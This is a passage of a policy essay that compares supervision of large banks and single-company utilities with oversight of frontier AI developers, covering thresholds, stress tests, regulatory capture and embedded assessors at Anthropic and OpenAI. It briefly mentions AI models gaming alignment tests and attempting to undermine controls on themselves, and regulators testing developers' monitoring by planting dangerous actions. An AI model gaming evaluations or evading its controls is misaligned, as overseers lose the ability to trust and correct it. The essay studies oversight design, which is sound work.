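Legislators can choose whom a law covers without naming anyone. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defended its threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to cover the models that would follow GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. No research had found that models became especially dangerous at that threshold. Laws often use rough proxies, but the drafters of this one knew which companies' models they were targeting.

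Suppose developer A spends $30 billion a year on AI research, B $22 billion, C $12 billion and D, a newer company, $4 billion. A law covers every developer that spends more than a certain threshold. D's spending grows by half each year, and for simplicity the others' stays the same.

| Threshold | Developers covered now | When D passes it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | A, B and C | After one year |
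| $11 billion | A, B and C | After three years |
| $15 billion | A and B | After four years |
| $25 billion | A | After five years |

Raising the threshold from $5 billion to $11 billion wouldn't change who is covered now, but it would keep D exempt for two more years. Raising it from $11 billion to $15 billion would exempt C. If the law requires a ten-week test before each release, C could then release every new model ten weeks sooner than A and B, even though the second change is smaller in dollars and might look technical. In an industry of 1,000 firms with widely varying spending, the same change would probably exempt dozens, and none could count on being the only one to gain.

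There might be a good reason to exempt C, such as its models being much less capable or the regulator having too few staff for three firms. But if C's models are as dangerous as the others', its lower spending is no reason to exempt it. Neither of the American constitutional protections would help much here, because a court would probably not treat a safety test as a punishment and would accept almost any rational reason for the threshold. Legislators could make favouritism easier to spot by publishing, with each proposed threshold, an estimate of how many developers it would add or remove, and explaining the change.

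### The only informed commentator

Before an American agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to the important ones. If the agency ignores strong evidence, a court may strike the rule down as arbitrary. This procedure works best when people with different interests know enough to correct one another.

Suppose an agency proposes a 12-week test for models above a threshold that only developer A has reached. A submits 200 pages of data suggesting that six weeks of testing would find nearly every problem. Five hundred members of the public write to support 12 weeks, but none has seen the model. A's rivals haven't built anything similar and may hope for a short test when they do. The agency may suspect that six weeks is too short, but all the detailed evidence supports A, and a judge might ask why the agency rejected it. A can shape the rule this way even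 if everything it submits is true, because it chooses what to measure and what to leave out.

Informed parties other than UBS also took part in the debate over the Federal Council's proposal. The Swiss central bank and FINMA both supported it, and the authorities estimated that it would cost UBS $20 billion, compared with UBS's own estimate of $23 billion to $24 billion. The figures were close enough that both sides were clearly arguing about the same thing, and the concessions in April may explain part of the gap. VAV (2026), an association of Swiss wealth management banks, also submitted a critical response, although the proposal doesn't directly affect its members.

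An AI regulator could get some of this benefit by paying outside specialists to check a developer's evidence before the comment period closes, with access to the model. It could also ask the developer for specific data instead of waiting to see what it submits. If A had to report every problem it found in its last 12-week test, and the week it found each one, the agency could judge for itself how many a six-week test would have missed.

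### When one firm's practice becomes the rule

A regulator that is unsure how to write a safety rule may copy what a careful developer already does. This saves time, and the regulator knows that at least one company can comply. But suppose developer A already records its models' actions with a system it built for its own computers, and the regulator requires every developer to use that method. The rule costs A nothing, but B has to spend $80 million replacing a system that worked just as well, and C has to give up a better one. A therefore has a reason to recommend its own practice. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that large companies do this.

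The regulator could avoid this by stating the result it wants. It might require every developer to detect at least 95% of dangerous actions that outside testers plant in its systems, and let each choose how. It would then have to run the tests and stop developers from learning to spot the planted actions. For simpler matters, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, copying one firm's practice does little harm.

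The laws in California and New York instead require each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it, so no developer has to copy a rival. However, a developer that makes precise, demanding promises is easier to catch breaking them than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". If the law sets no minimum for what the promises must contain, it may reward the vaguer company.

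### Limits on a regulator's discretion

Tailoring rules to each developer gives regulators discretion, which they could use to demand less of a friendly developer as well as more of a dangerous one. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give supervisors this discretion only when no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal, and concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. Even so, a legislature can limit the discretion. For instance, it might let a regulator set the length of pathogen tests at anywhere from four to 20 weeks, but not waive them.

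A regulator can treat developers equally and still fit its requirements to each one by setting a single standard and applying it to each developer separately. Every developer might have to show, with its own evidence and arguments, that its model adds no more than a certain level of risk. Engineers call the document that sets this out a safety case. The regulator could then ask C for 18 weeks of testing and A for four without favouring either. This works only if the standard is reasonably precise. If it requires only that risk be "acceptable", the regulator can justify nearly any decision, and the general wording provides little protection.

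Publishing the reasons for each decision makes it harder to hide a favour. If a regulator lets firm B test for eight weeks because its model can't use outside tools, firm A can ask for the same treatment when it builds a similar model, and the public can object if B later adds those tools. But when there are only three firms, a detailed explanation may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The regulator could publish the general reason and give the confidential details to a court or a legislative committee. Outsiders who see only the general reason can check very little, as with Ofwat's opinion on the Bristol Water merger, which was published with its figures removed.

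A right of appeal corrects mistakes, but mainly those that hurt companies. Suppose a regulator makes 20 mistakes, ten too strict and ten too lenient. If developers appeal against all the strict ones and win half, five strict mistakes and all ten lenient ones remain. Appeals would then make regulation more lenient overall, even with perfectly fair judges. Letting rivals or an independent public advocate appeal would help, though rivals might appeal just to delay one another. Appeals also need to be quick. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a year-long appeal lasts through three releases, and suspending the regulator's decision in the meantime would let the developer avoid it for all three, even if it eventually lost.

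Expiry dates suit rules for a single firm because the facts behind such rules may soon change. A special testing order might lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it with fresh reasons, or sooner if a general rule replaced it. Congress made a similar change when it followed its special law for Nixon with a general one. Expiry is riskier for basic protections that cover every developer, since companies could defeat a rule by delaying its renewal. It would be safer to set a review date and keep the rule in force until someone decides to change it.

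## Resident supervision of the largest banks

Bank supervisors have decades of experience in using their own judgment to oversee a few very large firms. In the United States, the Federal Reserve watches eight banking groups most closely, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, because the failure of any one of them could damage the whole financial system. Like the three or four frontier AI developers, these eight groups are too few for most statistical methods.

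### A team for each bank

In 2014 the Fed had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight groups, supported by specialists who worked across several banks. There are still eight groups, but the Fed is cutting its supervisory staff. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, announced that the supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. That division directs the teams, though most team members work for the Fed's regional banks.

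A team spends most of its time reading the bank's internal reports, some of which arrive daily. It also meets people throughout the bank, from directors to the heads of trading desks, and might ask a manager how he became comfortable with a risky decision. Each year the team picks a few subjects to examine in depth. It mostly judges whether the bank manages its risks well, but it checks the underlying figures itself when an answer seems wrong or the subject is especially important.

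Some bank supervisors are resident examiners, who work inside one bank. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, has long kept staff in the largest banks' offices, whereas British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Working inside the bank therefore seems to matter less than the legal right to see its records and question its staff.

### From a private warning to an order

An examiner who finds a problem usually starts with a private letter listing "matters requiring attention", which the bank must fix by an agreed date. If it doesn't, supervisors can make it sign a private agreement or lower its rating, which may stop it from buying other businesses. The next steps are public orders, fines and the removal of executives. In the worst case, the authorities can close the bank.

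Examiners' ratings and most of their findings are confidential, and the bank isn't allowed to disclose them. A rumour that examiners are worried could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether a year without public problems means that the bank is sound or that its supervisor is timid.

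### One question for every bank

A team that knows only one bank may not notice that the bank's practices are unusual. In a horizontal review, supervisors ask several banks the same question at the same time and compare the answers.

Suppose the supervisors ask all eight banks what share of their large business deposits would leave within a month in a crisis. Seven banks estimate 25% to 30%, and the eighth estimates 8%. Eight answers are far too few for the kind of equation Ofwat used for water companies, but the supervisors can see the difference without one and ask the eighth bank for its evidence. It may have unusually loyal customers, or it may be underestimating the risk.

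METR's pilot assessment of four AI developers in early 2026 was similar to a horizontal review of banks. METR obtained access to each company's most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Unlike banks, which can't refuse a horizontal review, all four developers took part voluntarily, so one with something to hide could have stayed out.

### A stress test for two banks

In a stress test, supervisors calculate how much capital each bank would have left after the same hypothetical recession. The Fed ran its first big test in 2009, on 19 banking groups, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Its 2025 test covered 22 banks, using a scenario in which unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell 33% and commercial property prices fell 30%. The Fed publishes each bank's result, although bank supervision is usually secret.

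Suppose banks A and B each have $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. In an imaginary recession, banks lose 3% of their mortgages, 18% of their credit card loans and 10% of their commercial property loans.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital before the recession | $65 billion (13%) | $55 billion (11%) |
| Loss on mortgages | 3% of $100 billion = $3 billion | 3% of $300 billion = $9 billion |
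| Loss on credit cards | 18% of $200 billion = $36 billion | 18% of $50 billion = $9 billion |
| Loss on commercial property | 10% of $100 billion = $10 billion | 10% of $50 billion = $5 billion |
| Income before loan losses | $24 billion | $13 billion |
| CET1 capital after the recession | $40 billion (8%) | $45 billion (9%) |

A looks safer than B before the test but weaker after it, because so much of its lending is through credit cards. The Fed uses the result to set each bank's capital requirement. Ignoring dividends and some surcharges, the requirement for a large bank is 4.5% plus the fall in its capital ratio during the test, or plus 2.5% if the fall is smaller than that. A's ratio falls by 5 percentage points, so it needs 9.5%. B's falls by 2, so the 2.5% minimum applies and it needs 7%.

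If A had done the calculation itself and assumed card losses of 12%, it would have ended with $52 billion, or 10.4%, and looked safer than B. To prevent this, the supervisor has to apply common loss rates as well as a common scenario.

The test works with two banks because the loss rates come from records of millions of loans over several recessions. AI regulators have no such records. They could plant the same 200 dangerous actions at each developer and count how many its monitoring system catches. If one system caught 190 and another 150, regulators would know which was better at catching them, even with only two developers. But they would have no data to show how much that difference changes the chance of a catastrophe.

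Using the same test for every firm also means that its blind spots apply to all of them, and firms learn to pass it. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models and ask for comments on its scenarios. Publishing the models would make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes, but also easier for banks to choose assets that do well in the test and badly in a real crisis. AI developers could likewise tailor their models to a test if a regulator published the exact questions in advance.

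### What supervisors missed

Close supervision didn't prevent the financial crisis of 2008. At Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender that failed that September, examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies since 2004, according to a 2011 Senate investigation. Its main supervisor kept accepting the lender's promises to fix them. The lender's fees also made up 12% to 15% of that supervisor's budget. If three equally large AI developers funded their supervisor through fees, each would pay a third of its budget.

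Even a large team of resident examiners can look in the wrong place. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office in London. The New York Times reported that the bank had about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from the OCC working inside it, but none in that office.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw $100 billion more the next. The Fed's own review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and were slow to make it fix the problems they did find.

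The bank's failure illustrates what can happen when a firm grows faster than its supervision. Its assets had tripled in two years, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and it hadn't yet faced its first Fed stress test. A test might not have caught the problem, because rising interest rates did much of the damage and the Fed's main scenarios at the time assumed that rates would fall. The failure is weak evidence of what the larger supervisory teams can do, since the bank wasn't one of the eight that get the most attention.

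These failures should be weighed against the studies described earlier, in which more closely supervised banks took less risk. Supervision seems to help on average, but officials with wide powers can still miss a problem, or find it and not act.

### Narrower grounds for criticism

American regulators have recently been limiting what examiners may criticise. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed that examiners formally criticise a bank only if its practices had materially harmed its finances or could be expected to, or if it had broken a banking law. The following month the Fed relaxed its rating system for the largest groups, so one poor rating out of three no longer prevents a group from counting as well managed.

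FDIC chairman Travis Hill defended a new rule of this kind as a way to focus oversight without weakening it (Law360, *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*). In June 2026 the agencies also proposed changes to CAMELS, the system for rating banks on their capital, management and other features. In *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*, Campbell (2026) expects the combined changes to transform how banks and their supervisors work.

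Supporters of the limits on bank examiners can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote a lot about governance and paid too little attention to interest rates. An examiner who raises 31 complaints may not make clear which one could cause the bank to fail. But a poor process is often the earliest sign of trouble, and by the time an examiner can show that financial harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the limits, partly because of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

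A similar limit would do more harm in AI supervision. Bank examiners can often estimate how much money a bad practice might lose, but nobody can yet estimate the harm from, say, a developer reading too few of its own agents' logs. A supervisor who had to show likely material harm might therefore never be able to raise the problem.

### A threat too costly to carry out

A restaurant inspector can close a filthy kitchen because diners can eat elsewhere. If one of n equal firms closes, each of the others has to grow by 1/(n − 1) to serve the closed firm's customers. That is about 0.1% with 900 firms, 6% with 18 and 50% with three.

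Closing one of three AI developers would also leave the regulator with only two to compare, and give the lead to rivals that might be no more careful. The developer knows this, so it may not take the threat seriously. If its owners would lose $500 billion in a closure but think there is only a 0.1% chance of one, their expected loss is $500 million, and a certain fine of $1 billion would deter them more.

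Bank regulators have tried to make closing a large bank less disruptive. Since the 2008 crisis, the largest American banks have had to write resolution plans, known as living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without a public bailout or a wider panic. They must also issue long-term debt that can absorb losses if they fail. In April 2016 the Fed and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight largest. Wells Fargo's revised plan was still inadequate that December, so the regulators barred the bank from setting up new international units or buying non-bank businesses until it corrected the plan, which it did in 2017.

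No American bank of that size has yet failed under such a plan. The Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse in 2023 but arranged the takeover by UBS instead. Governments may still be unwilling to use such plans in a crisis.

Graduated penalties avoid the problem because regulators can impose them without closing the bank. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed in 2018 barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Customers kept their accounts and the bank stayed open, but its owners lost years of growth because the Fed didn't lift the cap until June 2025.

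An AI supervisor could similarly limit the computing power a developer uses for training, or stop it from using a particular model internally, while customers kept the models they already had. The developer could prepare by writing a plan for how it would keep serving hospitals and other important users, and who would guard its models if it closed. A limit on training would still help the developer's rivals, which makes the penalty more frightening to the developer but also riskier for the public if those rivals are less careful.

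### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills defines supervision as the power to demand information, combined with discretion over how to respond to it. He would base it on something close to a licence. The law would forbid anyone to train a model above a certain amount of computing power without submitting to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them and sit in on internal meetings.

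At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. This would be useful because rivals that discuss these practices directly risk an antitrust lawsuit. If serious dangers appeared, supervisors could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Revoking a licence would be as hard as closing a large bank, so supervisors would probably rely mostly on the smaller powers.

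Many of the worst risks from AI are still speculative, and Wills thinks supervisors could learn about the technology now and intervene later if needed. They would also see models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gives a good reason for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checking the final version of a model just before release could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

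Resident teams are affordable when there are so few firms. Placing 20 people at each of four developers would take 80 people. If each person cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $32 million, or $8 million per developer. That is 1.6% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer under California's law, and a much smaller share of what the leading companies earn. Teams of the same size at 900 firms would take 18,000 people and cost $7.2 billion. Finding even 80 people with the right skills would be the hard part. Wills doubts that governments will match the industry's pay, but thinks some experts would accept less in return for real influence over decisions.

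He concedes several risks besides deference to the industry. Supervisors might expand their remit until they neglected the worst dangers, or hold back useful products. Companies might not know in advance what would satisfy their supervisors. A supervisor with secrets from every leading developer would also be a very attractive target for hackers. Having few firms makes this worse, because one break-in could expose secrets from the whole frontier.

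The comparison with banking is weakest on standards. Bank examiners can measure capital and liquidity in ways that most of the industry accepts. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Good scores on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to game it. The lack of accepted measures strengthens the case for letting officials gather information, though it also makes their verdicts harder to trust.

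### Assessors inside Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. These evaluators are embedded assessors, outsiders whom a developer admits by agreement. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer have assessors who see roughly what the company's own risk team sees and publish their findings with limited redactions. He cited bank supervision as a precedent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

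Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It concedes that there are no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

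The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more independent. Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, desks and access to internal tools, and encouraged its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

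Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR used this kind of access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review, which was broader than the October redaction terms, but METR could disclose whether that had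 affected its conclusions.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September too. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

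Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI had to approve the staff, and it decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. Its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

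METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is not comparable to employee-level access.

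| | Examiner at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly any record or employee, by law | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the public learns | Formal orders and stress-test results, but few other findings | METR's reports | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
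| What the company can remove | Doesn't apply | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Power to give orders | Yes, through the regulator | None | None | None |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx's complaint is serious because bank supervisors learn much of what they know from conversations that no report would have prompted.

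### Can an examiner without powers do the job?

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison with bank examiners is wrong. According to 凤凰网, she points out that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, while embedded assessors can only investigate and report. She argues that if a developer picks the assessors, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look like an internal compliance department, which the developer could set up without the government's help.

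Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that an audit matters only if a bad result has consequences. She also thinks a body independent of the companies should decide who is qualified to audit them and what the auditors may examine.

Supervision requires information as well as powers, and information has often been the scarcer of the two. A regulator that doesn't know about a danger can't order a developer to fix it. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, accepts that it has no veto, but says it can force a developer to make an informed decision before release. Assessors can also tell the public what they find, which bank examiners mostly can't. Depositors never saw the 31 warnings about Silicon Valley Bank, whereas anyone can read that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold.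 Investors, customers and governments can then act on that information, and the European Commission already has the power to demand changes to a model.

Julie Andersen Hill also objects that examiners need rules defining what is forbidden, and that frontier AI has none. This supports her view that these assessors aren't supervisors, but it is also a reason not to give them strong powers yet. Published evidence could help regulators write the rules.

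The reply is fairly convincing for METR's work at Anthropic but much less so for the agreements at OpenAI. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the foundation's safety committee, but not the public. None of the four assessors could order OpenAI to stop using that model, and OpenAI doesn't have to invite any of them back.

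## Regulating a utility that has no peers

Britain has one company that runs its main railway network and three that own its high-voltage electricity lines. Their regulators can't set targets by comparing many companies with each other, as Ofwat did with 18 water companies. They have had to compare each company with something else, such as its own past, its branches or similar companies abroad.

### A company's own past

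Network Rail owns and maintains most of Britain's railway tracks, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) regulates it. The ORR can most easily compare Network Rail's performance with that of an earlier year, but the result depends heavily on which year it picks. The trade outlet Railway Supply reports that the productivity of rail infrastructure rose 7% in 2024–25 but was still 7% below its level of ten years earlier.

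A company can also do well against its own past costs while its network gets older. According to ORR's *Annual assessment of Network Rail 2025 to 2026*, Network Rail made £614 million of efficiency savings that year, £25 million more than forecast. It expects to save £4.1 billion over the five years to 2029, more than its original target of £3.9 billion. But in England and Wales it now expects to do only 83% of the renewal work it originally planned, and will probably miss its targets for the condition of its track and equipment. ORR thinks inflation is the main reason. Cancelled work isn't supposed to count as an efficiency saving, so Network Rail may well have met its target honestly.

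Targets based on past results also give a company a reason to hold back. Suppose a company can spend £30 million on a reorganisation that saves £10 million a year, and every five years the regulator cuts its allowance to match its actual costs. If the company reorganises at the start of the first year, it keeps £50 million of savings and gains £20 million overall. If it reorganises at the start of the fourth year, it keeps only £20 million and loses £10 million, so it will wait for the next five-year period. If the regulator adjusted the allowance every year, the company would keep only £10 million and would never reorganise.

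Each improvement makes the next target harder, so the company improves less than it could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Shleifer's yardstick avoids it because a company's target depends on its peers' costs. If a company has no peers, the regulator can instead let it keep each saving for five full years, no matter when it makes the saving, but customers then wait longer for lower prices.

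Ofgem, the energy regulator, once assumed that electricity transmission companies would beat their targets, so it reduced their investors' allowed return in advance. One of the companies appealed, and in 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority ruled against this "outperformance wedge", according to SSEN Transmission's *CMA Final Determinations* (2021).

### Five regions under one management

In its 2008 and 2013 reviews, ORR compared Network Rail with other European railways to help set the company's efficiency targets. After the second review, Network Rail's costs generally rose instead of falling as expected, according to CEPA's *Evidence on top-down efficiency adjustments for Network Rail*, a study for the regulator. ORR also lacked good, consistent data from other countries. Since its 2018 review, it has mostly compared parts of Network Rail with one another.

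Network Rail has five regions, which contain 35 local maintenance units. ORR's *Cost benchmarking of Network Rail's maintenance and renewals expenditure* (2024) uses statistical models to predict what each should spend, given features such as track length, traffic and local wages. In 2023–24, every region's maintenance spending was between 4% below and 1% above the prediction. The local units varied far more. Doncaster spent 32% less than predicted, and Sandwell & Dudley spent 82% more. Seven of the 35 units differed from their predictions by more than 20%.

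These gaps don't necessarily reflect good or bad management. Sandwell & Dudley's region blamed the complicated tracks around Birmingham New Street station, which the model may not fully account for. Units also do work for one another without always moving the costs to the right account, whereas separate companies would bill each other. Network Rail's Eastern region thinks misallocated costs may explain why Doncaster looked cheap and Peterborough expensive, with the two errors roughly cancelling out.

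The close agreement between regions is less reassuring than it looks. The regional model has twelve explanatory variables and 60 yearly observations from only five regions. One of the variables is the region's own maintenance spending in the previous year. If a region spent 10% more last year, the model predicts about 4% more spending this year. A region that overspent by 10% every year would therefore seem to overspend by only about 6%.

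Comparing regions also can't show whether the whole company is wasteful, because a bad decision at head office could raise costs in all five regions. After adjusting for traffic and other factors, ORR found that maintenance spending had risen by an average of 4% a year above inflation since 2010–11. The cause might be inefficiency or something the model leaves out.

Regional figures are still useful for deciding where to investigate. In July 2024 ORR ordered the Wales & Western region to carry out an improvement plan because it was concerned about train performance there. By March 2026 cancellations and delays had fallen substantially, and the region had satisfied the order. For costs, however, ORR has also returned to comparisons with foreign railways, and it invited bids for a new one in *Benchmarking of international railway infrastructure managers' expenditure* (2025).

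### Comparing electricity grids across Europe

Many European countries have only one electricity transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage grid, so their regulators have pooled data to compare operators across countries. The Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER) reports that the comparison it ran in 2018 and 2019 covered 46 gas and electricity operators from 16 countries. Seventeen of the operators ran electricity grids.

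CEER's consultant, Sumicsid, used data envelopment analysis, which compares each operator with a mixture of others. Suppose three operators each spend €100 million a year. P runs 1,000 km of lines and 20 substations, Q runs 400 km and 50 substations, and R runs 560 km and 28 substations. An operator made up of half of P and half of Q would run 700 km of lines and 35 substations for the same €100 million. R runs 80% as much of each, so its efficiency score is 80%, and the method implies that R could do its work for €80 million.

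R might object that most of its lines cross mountains, which makes them expensive. If the regulator counts mountain lines as a separate output and neither P nor Q has any, no mixture of the two can match R, so R's score rises to 100% however much it wastes. Wages, land prices and planning rules also vary between countries. As with English water companies, a regulator can't allow for every difference between so few operators, but if it allows for too few, it will mistake unavoidable costs for waste.

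CEER's *Pan-European cost-efficiency benchmark for electricity transmission system operators* (2019) didn't publish individual operators' results, and each national regulator could decide whether to use them. The operators jointly hired the consultancy Oxera to check the study. In *A critical assessment of TCB18 electricity* (2020), Oxera concluded that regulators couldn't use the scores in their current form, and made 15 recommendations. The operators had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check it without the individual scores.

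European regulators had been working on efficiency comparisons since 2008, and CEER began another round in 2021 that ended in 2024. CEER's *TCB21 cover note* (2024) gives the round's main aim as a robust and methodologically sound basis for estimating efficiency.

### An imaginary efficient company

A regulator that has no similar companies to compare a utility with can compare it with an imaginary one. Sweden did this for its local electricity networks in 2003. It had well over a hundred network companies, but the method would work with only one. The regulator used a computer model to design a new network connecting all of a company's customers, based on their locations and electricity use, and to calculate its cost at standard prices. If the real company charged much more than the imaginary one would need to, the regulator could investigate and order it to repay customers.

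A real company inherits old lines and has to follow streets and property boundaries, so it can always argue that the imaginary network is unrealistic. The model was also fragile, since moving the points on its map by five metres could change the result by about €5 million. Companies fought the regulator's decisions in court, and the regulator formally abandoned the model in 2009 (Wallnerström and Bertling, 2010, *Laws and Regulations of Swedish Power Distribution Systems 1996-2012*). Sweden then switched to controlling companies' revenue in advance.

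The new system included efficiency requirements based on comparisons between real companies, but those may not have worked well either. SNS's *Analyzing prices and regulations in the Swedish electricity network market* (2022) found no statistically significant relationship between the requirements and companies' reported costs.

Chile has used model companies to set electricity prices since the 1980s. For many years the regulator and the companies each commissioned a study of what an efficient distribution company would cost. The final figure was a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the regulator's study and one third on the companies'. If the regulator's study came to 90 and the companies' to 120, the result was 100. The companies could raise it to 110 by claiming 150, so they had a strong incentive to exaggerate. Chile ended this arrangement in a 2019 reform.

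### Reading the plans line by line

With only three companies to regulate, Ofgem can examine each one's spending plans in detail. National Grid owns the high-voltage electricity lines in England and Wales, SP Transmission those in southern Scotland, and SSEN Transmission those in northern Scotland. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) sets out how much they may spend between April 2026 and March 2031. Excluding costs that it handles separately, Ofgem assessed plans worth £12.0 billion and allowed £10.3 billion. It removed £0.4 billion because the companies hadn't shown that the work was needed, £0.7 billion because it thought the work could be done more cheaply, and £0.5 billion because it expects every company to become 1% more efficient each year.

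Ofgem still compared the companies where it could, such as on the cost of a standard piece of equipment. But it assessed 67% of their main capital spending, excluding allowances for risk, by studying the evidence for each item instead of using a cost benchmark. That share had been 58% in the draft decision five months earlier, before the companies persuaded Ofgem that some past costs were a poor guide to the future.

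Ofgem's statistical models worked poorly with only three companies to compare, much as the arithmetic of yardstick competition would suggest. When Ofgem added forecasts to its models of overheads, such as project management and office staff, the results depended heavily on whether any one company was included. In one test, the companies' planned overheads for 2027 to 2031 were 2.2 to 3.4 times what the models predicted. When Ofgem used a broader set of the companies' own forecasts, the range was 0.8 to 1.2 times. For the final allowances, it gave models based on past costs a weight of only 30% and based the rest on each company's own circumstances.

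Line-by-line review relies on evidence from the company under review. Ofgem's draft would have cut the companies' plans by about £3.1 billion, but Ofgem reduced the cut to £1.7 billion after they responded. Some of that reduction was clearly justified, since National Grid had found errors in Ofgem's modelling, and new evidence led Ofgem to approve about £0.9 billion of projects it had rejected. But the companies had reason to look only for errors that made their allowances too small.

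For some costs, including the replacement of security equipment, Ofgem used the company's past cost per item or its forecast, whichever was lower. A company that finds a cheaper way of working will therefore get a smaller allowance next time. SP Transmission wanted companies that beat Ofgem's benchmarks for capital projects to receive the benchmark amount, as a reward for efficient plans. Ofgem refused because customers would pay more and because a separate scheme already rewarded good plans. SP Transmission earned an extra return of 0.065 percentage points from the part of that scheme that judged companies' costs.

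A company that spends more or less than its allowance shares the difference with customers. It bears 25% of the first 5% of any overspend, 10% of the next 15%, and 5% of anything beyond that. On an allowance of £10 billion, a £3 billion overspend would cost the company £125 million, £150 million and £50 million, or £325 million in total. Customers would pay the remaining £2.7 billion, approximately. A regulator can safely set only weaker incentives when it knows less about the right cost. Ofgem was unsure of its own cost estimates and didn't want to ruin a company over them, so it chose low rates.

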